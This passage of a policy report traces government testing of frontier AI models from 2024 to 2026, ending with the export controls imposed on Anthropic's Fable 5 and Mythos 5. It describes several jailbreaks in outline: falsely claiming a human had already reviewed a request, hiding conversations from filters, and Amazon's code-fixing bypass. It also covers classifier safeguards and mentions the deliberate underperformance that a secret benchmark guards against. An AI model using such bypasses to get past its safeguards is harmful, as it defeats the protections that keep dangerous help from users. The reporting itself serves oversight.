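Both tests also covered biology, though only US AISI published its findings. Claude mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Tools also improved o1's biology scores. Specialists from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies helped US AISI test o1.

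The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. US AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. UK AISI also used private ones and found that it could "routinely" get around the safeguards. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. Developers may also have further protections, such as monitoring their customers. NIST cautioned that no one could determine how risky the model was from these results alone. Anthropic launched the model as an upgrade to its existing product, and the institutes' published summary mentions no change in response to their findings.

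The technical reports on Claude and o1 both warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. The testers had limited time and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so they may have underestimated what the models could do. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and lacked some of the public version's safeguards. Customers had neither report at launch, because the Claude report came out four weeks later and the o1 report thirteen days later.

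UK AISI had taken the same position from the start. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that the institute is "not a regulator" and is not responsible for developers' decisions to release. By November 2024 it had evaluated 16 models, most of them already public. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, who were the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote that the tests were not "government safety certificates". They had an obvious reason to say so, because the government would have shared the blame if an official certificate had turned out to be wrong.

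### New names, and flaws that companies fixed

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on February 14, and ministers said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

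The American body kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported, although many observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and signed more with other developers in May 2026. The narrower focus on security may have helped, because officials who disliked rules on AI could still want to know whether a model would help a hacker or a terrorist.

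The clearest successes of testing date from this period. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. ChatGPT Agent was already on the market, so the work did not delay its launch.

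Anthropic gave a similar account that month. Government testers had found they could fool its safeguards by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed a request, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. The testers also devised a jailbreak that hid harmful conversations from the company's filters. Anthropic said this led it to redesign the system, because a patch for one trick would not have stopped similar ones.

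The models remained vulnerable after these repairs. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes two years of tests. Safeguards improved over that period, but testers could still get around them in every system they tried.

The most prominent dispute over a 2025 launch concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies had promised to assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, and to be open about how they did so, including any part that governments played. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments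 and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had examined the model. This answers the charge that nobody checked the model, but not the complaint about late publication.

### What a tester could change without a veto

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that testing means little unless a regulator can also block a release. It compared testing without that power to a drug company setting the standards for its own trials, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It also feared that a developer might submit one version of a model for testing and sell another with different safeguards.

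The 2025 repairs show that testers with no legal power can find dangerous flaws and get developers to fix them. But these were favourable cases. OpenAI had good reason to fix a flaw in its own product, and could do it quickly. A veto would matter most when a problem would take months to fix, or when a dangerous ability is also what customers are paying for, because testers have far less influence in those cases.

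It's hard to tell how often such problems arose. TIME reported in January 2025 that UK AISI often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Developers may have fixed many more flaws than the public knows about, or ignored some warnings.

Governments also gained technical expertise, regardless of how the companies responded. UK AISI says the British department responsible for AI had a single AI researcher in 2023. A year later, the institute employed more than thirty technical researchers, who could compare models from rival developers and judge a company's safety claims for themselves. Ilott and Leung saw this expertise as a basis for governments to decide "if, when and how to intervene". The US government's first known request to restrict a launch came only in June 2026, so the earlier tests provide no evidence of whether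 a developer would have waited if officials had asked.

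## April to June 2026: a model that finds software flaws leads to a voluntary review

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing working attacks on them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

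The same skill helps people who repair software, so Anthropic tried to give them a head start. Under Project Glasswing, it shared the model with eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. These organisations could use the model to find flaws in their own and open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials, but nothing in its announcement suggests that they had asked it to hold the model back.

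A wider release would have needed safeguards that block attackers but not security staff, who often make the same requests. In June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. Some observers dismissed the decision to withhold the model as publicity, although British government testers had already examined the model themselves.

### A simulated attack on a company network

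UK AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes an attacker 32 steps to take over, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Staff gave the model access to the network, told it to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At the price Anthropic had set for partners after their free use ran out, one attempt would cost at most $12,500, which would hardly deter criminals who expected a large ransom.

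The simulated network was an easier target than a well-run company's. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but UK AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against good defences. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial control systems.

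Later tests suggested that withholding one model would protect the public only briefly. In UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

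### The White House and the list of users

After the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the model. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, but by mid-April the White House was negotiating with the company over using the model in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went to the White House on April 17, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was seeking wider access.

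On April 29 an administration official said the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to then give the model to about 70 more organisations, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) put the number at 120, which is probably the total after the expansion, since Anthropic already had about 50 partners. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that officials feared Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more users without hampering the government's own work. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Officials may also have worried about security, because a small group of unauthorised users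 had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it described as several weeks of collaboration with its partners, the software and security industries, and the US government. The objection seems to have delayed the expansion by about a month without making it smaller. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic chose the first partners itself, while officials influenced when the second group joined and perhaps who was in it. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published what officials asked for in May or whether they reviewed the list of organisations.

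This was probably a case of informal approval, though it concerned expanding a limited release, not a launch. It also shows that officials may restrict access for reasons other than public safety. If the reported motive is right, they were protecting their own supply of a scarce service. The organisations that joined in June included power, water and healthcare providers, which needed time to repair their systems too.

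### The May 5 testing agreements

On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it now had agreements with five developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers could measure what a model could do without having to get around its refusals. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing on classified systems.

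CAISI did not publish the agreements, and its announcement leaves out how long before a launch a developer should hand over its model, whether the developer must wait for the results, and what happens if testers find something dangerous. It also does not list the 40 evaluations or give their findings. The figure shows that CAISI did a lot of testing, but not whether any developer changed a launch because of it.

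Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement without explanation, as Rozen (2026) reported on May 11 in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. CAISI's staff had been ordered to take the page down but did not know why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce officials and the intelligence agencies were arguing at the time over who should test models. ONCD had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials thought this would make developers less willing to cooperate and lead other countries to see the tests as a weapon.

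In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He said CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

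### Whether a president can compel a review

Also on May 5, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president probably could not force developers to submit their models, and did not need to. Ball is the former Trump adviser who later criticised the request to OpenAI, and Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. They considered three statutes but cautioned that the administration had not yet explained what authority it thought it had.

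The most likely legal basis for making companies hand over their models was the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used to require companies to report test results. Title I of the Act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and give them priority. Title III offers loan guarantees and grants to encourage production of critical goods. Title VII lets the government collect information from companies, a power officials have normally used to inspect books and premises for weak points in military supply. Ball and Frazier found that a demand to hand over an AI model did not fit any of these powers. Biden's reporting requirement is easier to defend as information collection, but it would not have given government testers a model to examine.

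Ball and Frazier gave the other two statutes much less attention. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict transactions in response to a foreign threat, and the Communications Act of 1934 covers telephone and radio networks. They thought courts would probably not accept stretching either law to cover a review of American companies' models.

They proposed instead that developers give CAISI a new model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model would expose important systems to attack, it would immediately tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and services such as electricity and water. CISA's director would then decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. If so, CISA could draw on an existing response fund to help public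 bodies and companies look for weaknesses, detect intruders and strengthen their networks.

Ball and Frazier thought fear of blame would lead developers to agree. A company would not want it reported that it had skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks. They imagined a model launched a few days before the November elections, after which politicians might claim that hackers had used it to tamper with the vote. They also expected developers to prefer a short, fixed test to a compulsory review.

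Fear of blame is probably not enough by itself. Victims of a cyberattack often can't tell which model the attacker used, if any, and each developer can point to its rivals once several have similar models. In 2024, most leading developers reportedly launched models without the British test they had been expected to allow, and faced few visible consequences. Those models were much less dangerous, so a developer would have more to fear after an attack in 2026. But it would still have to weigh the risk of a scandal against weeks of lost sales.

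Developers gave other reasons for cooperating. In early May, company sources told Axios that they hoped to avoid "more draconian steps" by the government and to get defensive tools to security teams sooner (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). Ball and Frazier's legal analysis weakens the first motive. If the president can't compel a review, a developer has less reason to accept a voluntary one, unless it expects Congress to act or officials to find another law. Ball and Frazier did not discuss export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

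The government probably could not have made good use of the time either. CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the beginning of 2025, had no permanent director and was not among the agencies that first received Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An industry source described it as "at the table, not in the game", although it planned to hire more than 300 people. The legal test is also awkward to apply, because the launch of a capable model makes many attacks more likely without indicating a specific one. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Two or three weeks might be enough for an urgent warning and a few critical repairs, but hardly for dealing with that many flaws.

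### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

At the same time, the White House was considering a more formal role for itself. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the idea to the FDA's approval of medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down his remarks (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The Information reported that by May 19, when ONCD briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, the plan was a voluntary framework under which developers would share models with the government up to 90 days before release.

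President Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, with technology executives present. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had all spoken to the president since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

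Sacks had a reasonable case against the order. Developers were already working with the government, so a new procedure might cause delays without improving security much. He also feared that a voluntary review would later become compulsory. Earlier in May he had argued that Chinese and other models would gain advanced hacking abilities within six months whatever American companies did, and that the government should strengthen the country's systems instead of restraining its developers.

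Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without an agreed procedure, officials would still seek access to models, but privately and on terms that varied by case. After a serious attack, the White House would have to improvise under pressure and would probably overreach. Their argument also weakens part of Sacks' case, because early access was meant to give defenders time to strengthen their systems. Sacks' objection to the length of the window was stronger, since 90 days is a large part of the few months in which a frontier model earns most of its money.

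The industry was divided. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, while Musk helped to stop it, although his company xAI had just signed a testing agreement with CAISI. A developer may accept tests but oppose a formal review. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to make testing compulsory.

The cancelled draft called for a "voluntary framework" and already contained the clause ruling out a compulsory licence, according to the leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The leaked copy has no exact date, so the version prepared for signature may have differed slightly, but The Information's account of the May 19 briefing also describes the plan as voluntary. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* wrongly describes a mandatory 90-day review that Trump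 later replaced with a voluntary one, possibly because officials had discussed more ambitious ideas earlier that month.

Trump signed the order on June 2 without a ceremony. The section on model review was otherwise unchanged in substance, but the window fell from 90 days to 30, and the lead agencies now also had to consult the commerce secretary. The White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would chill free speech and innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

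### Section 3 of the June order

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to prepare a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. A model that scores above a threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

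The text in the Federal Register sets out what a developer would be able to do under the framework:

1. It can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, which receive the model early so that they can protect important systems.

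The 30-day period ends when the partners receive the model, although some press reports describe it as a wait before public release. The order does not set how long the partners have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month. Thirty days is also a maximum with no minimum, so a developer that gave officials two days would still fit the wording.

Choosing partners jointly gave officials a larger role than they had in the first round of Project Glasswing, when Anthropic chose its own. This makes sense because the government may know which power company or hospital network is most exposed, while the developer knows who can use the model safely. But early access is commercially valuable, and Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that officials could use it to favor some companies over others. The order does not define a trusted partner or provide a way to settle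 disagreements over who should be one.

The decision to have the NSA set the threshold was equally contentious. The agency has expertise in hacking and can use secret intelligence in its tests. Keeping the benchmark secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on it. But Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may be unable to tell in advance whether their models qualify, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, approved of the voluntary design but feared that the government could use the NSA director's discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

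The order leaves several practical matters to the framework or unsettled. It does not specify whether "access" means using the model over the internet or receiving its weights, or whether a developer should submit the model with safeguards on. It leaves the terms of confidentiality to later negotiation. It also leaves unclear whether the NSA's director alone decides that a model has passed the threshold, and whether a revised model needs a new review. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order provides no new money and leaves open which organisations should do the technical work of building the benchmark.

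*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, argued that the order mostly extended existing practice to more agencies, because the main developers already let CAISI test their models. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, called the order's voluntary character a fiction. Thierer expected officials to use such open-ended orders to gain control over other aspects of AI.

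Section 3(c), which rules out a compulsory licence or prior clearance, does not settle that disagreement, because officials can still ask a developer to wait. The most important omission is what should happen when a review finds that a model is dangerous. Before the cancelled ceremony, sources familiar with the draft said that it put off this question (Mitchell 2026, *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*). The signed order does not answer it either, so officials who found a serious danger under section 3 could warn the developer and ask it to delay or limit the launch, but could not order it to do so.

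## June 2026: Anthropic declines a request and the government uses export law

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed the June order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for the Project Glasswing partners only. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the Commerce directive, and by about 10 p.m. that day no customer could use either version.

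### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 ran alongside classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Another classifier checked for distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains a competing model on the answers. Mythos 5 had no hacking classifiers because its users needed to ask about hacking.

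Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still reach only harmless material. Even so, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, which would get the model to help with a wide range of hacking tasks. But Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test, and said that ruling out such jailbreaks was probably impossible.

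### From a phone call to the Commerce directive

Officials and Anthropic had already fallen out over who could use Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. It also cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said the company acted without any threat (*They screwed us*, 2026). The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

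The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he had first mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

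On Friday senior officials met, then reached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the early afternoon. Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were among those who joined three calls with him. They urged him to withdraw the model and work with the government on the flaw. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m.

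The two sides disagree about much of the rest, and most of the people who described it did so anonymously.

| | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June order and knew that a jailbreak could happen | Officials tested the model, knew the launch date and approved it, or at least did not object |
| Friday's calls | Officials begged Anthropic for hours to work with them | Officials called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat |
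| Anthropic's answer | It refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | It never refused to resolve the issue |
| The jailbreak | It unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and a check with the NSA gave officials "proof" | It exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find |

Anthropic's side has given two accounts of the launch, one stronger than the other. A source close to the company told Axios that the government did not object, while a person close to it told Reuters that Anthropic had received approval (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a record that would settle the matter. A developer can easily overestimate an unwritten agreement, and officials can easily withdraw it. The complaint about the June order is weak, however, because the order was voluntary and agencies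 had not yet written its procedure.

The accounts of Friday's calls are easier to reconcile. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have run out at 2:30, and the letter came almost three hours later, so officials left some time for persuasion. But a request with a 90-minute limit is close to an order. Both sides agree that officials wanted the models offline and that Anthropic kept them running until it was legally obligated to stop.

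The disagreement about the jailbreak matters most, and Anthropic has published far more about it than the government has. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. On June 12, Anthropic described the results as a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, which the earlier statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

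Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. But David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Officials have not published the NSA's findings, so outsiders can't check whether the agency saw something that Anthropic missed.

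Worry about foreign users explains the scope of the directive better than a jailbreak of Fable 5 does. A jailbreak alone cannot explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had no hacking safeguards to get past. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not brought this up when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls. In his letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick said he was acting because of the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

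### Why a ban on foreigners removed the models for everyone

Under US export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to either model, wherever that person was. US citizens and permanent residents could keep using the models.

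Anthropic already barred use from within China, but a customer's location does not show their nationality, and the company had no reliable way to check it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that business accounts made this harder, because a customer may have built a model into internal tools or software agents that pass on requests from all its staff, some of them foreign. The order took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in an evening, so it switched the models off for all of them.

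The directive was therefore much broader than the request. Officials had asked Anthropic to take down one flawed product while it made repairs. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from the American and allied organisations that were using it to repair their own systems. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that controls on foreign employees could even shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), a Deutsche Bank analyst warned that a lasting restriction would be bad for US technology companies, whose valuations assume that they can sell worldwide.

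### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16, according to Herrera and Nolan, and resumed later that week.

Mythos 5 returned first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the version that returned later, but officials knew who would be using it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases",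 but did not explain what this involved.

On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the wrong people would obtain them, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad.

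In the meantime, Anthropic had changed one safeguard by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which had led other officials to demand a recall.

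The company also made four promises about its future dealings with the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
- It will report significant jailbreaks promptly and share the repairs, so that officials can test them independently.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
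- It will work towards a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

It is unclear how much of what Anthropic promised was a condition for getting the models back. Anthropic presented the promises as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing, and neither side has published an agreement that lists conditions.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities that existing tools do not, worked for many kinds of attack, took little skill to turn into a real attack, or was easy for others to find. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low for added ability, since weaker models could do the same things, but high for ease of use. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on a scale before June 12, they could at least have argued about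 the same question.

### How one letter can create a licence requirement

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS normally imposes broad controls by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also privately notify a single company that certain exports now need a licence. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. It binds the recipient immediately, and other companies may never learn of it. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received some in 2025.

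Lutnick relied on two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS send such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second provision before.

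Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned this shortcut on June 18. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the Act requires it to do before controlling an emerging technology. They also asked whether Commerce had measured competing models against the same standard.

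### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

An export licence requirement applies only if something is exported. Fable's weights stayed on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented, and customers received only the model's answers. The government's lawyers could still defend the directive in at least three ways.

Export controls could start with a model's weights, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest fit because the weights are the technology itself. A control on the weights would cover foreign employees who handle them directly, but not ordinary customers, who never receive them.

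They could instead treat the answers as the export. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. Instructions for building such software might qualify, and answers do reach the customer. Rozenshtein thinks this theory is arguable. But it supports controlling only certain answers, whereas Lutnick restricted every use of both models, including help with spreadsheets. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

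The last possibility is distillation. If a foreign developer can copy much of a model's ability by questioning it at length, giving that developer access may amount to slowly transferring the technology. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. With enough work, a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should hardly make a chat with a model one.

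BIS's past statements also count against the directive. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, it told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. The bill is some evidence that members thought existing law did not go that far, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

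The mismatch with section 744.22(b) is harder to justify. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But the provision concerns named countries, and Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, wherever they were. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the authority plausible on its face but doubted that remote use is an export. The directive's legal basis was therefore probably stronger for Anthropic's own foreign researchers than for the customers, who were by far the larger group.

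No court had ruled on the directive when the controls ended. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide. The next developer to receive such a letter would face the same uncertainty and lose revenue while it waited for a ruling.

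### Would the same standard halt every launch?

Anthropic protested on June 12 that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government held every developer to that standard. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute, because no developer knows how to build a model that nobody can jailbreak. Journalists reported in the week after the directive that officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass.

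One official told Axios that only models at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and that other models fell below it. In June this would have exempted nearly every launch except Anthropic's. The exemption would not have lasted long for competitors, because they were close behind, as UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 had shown.

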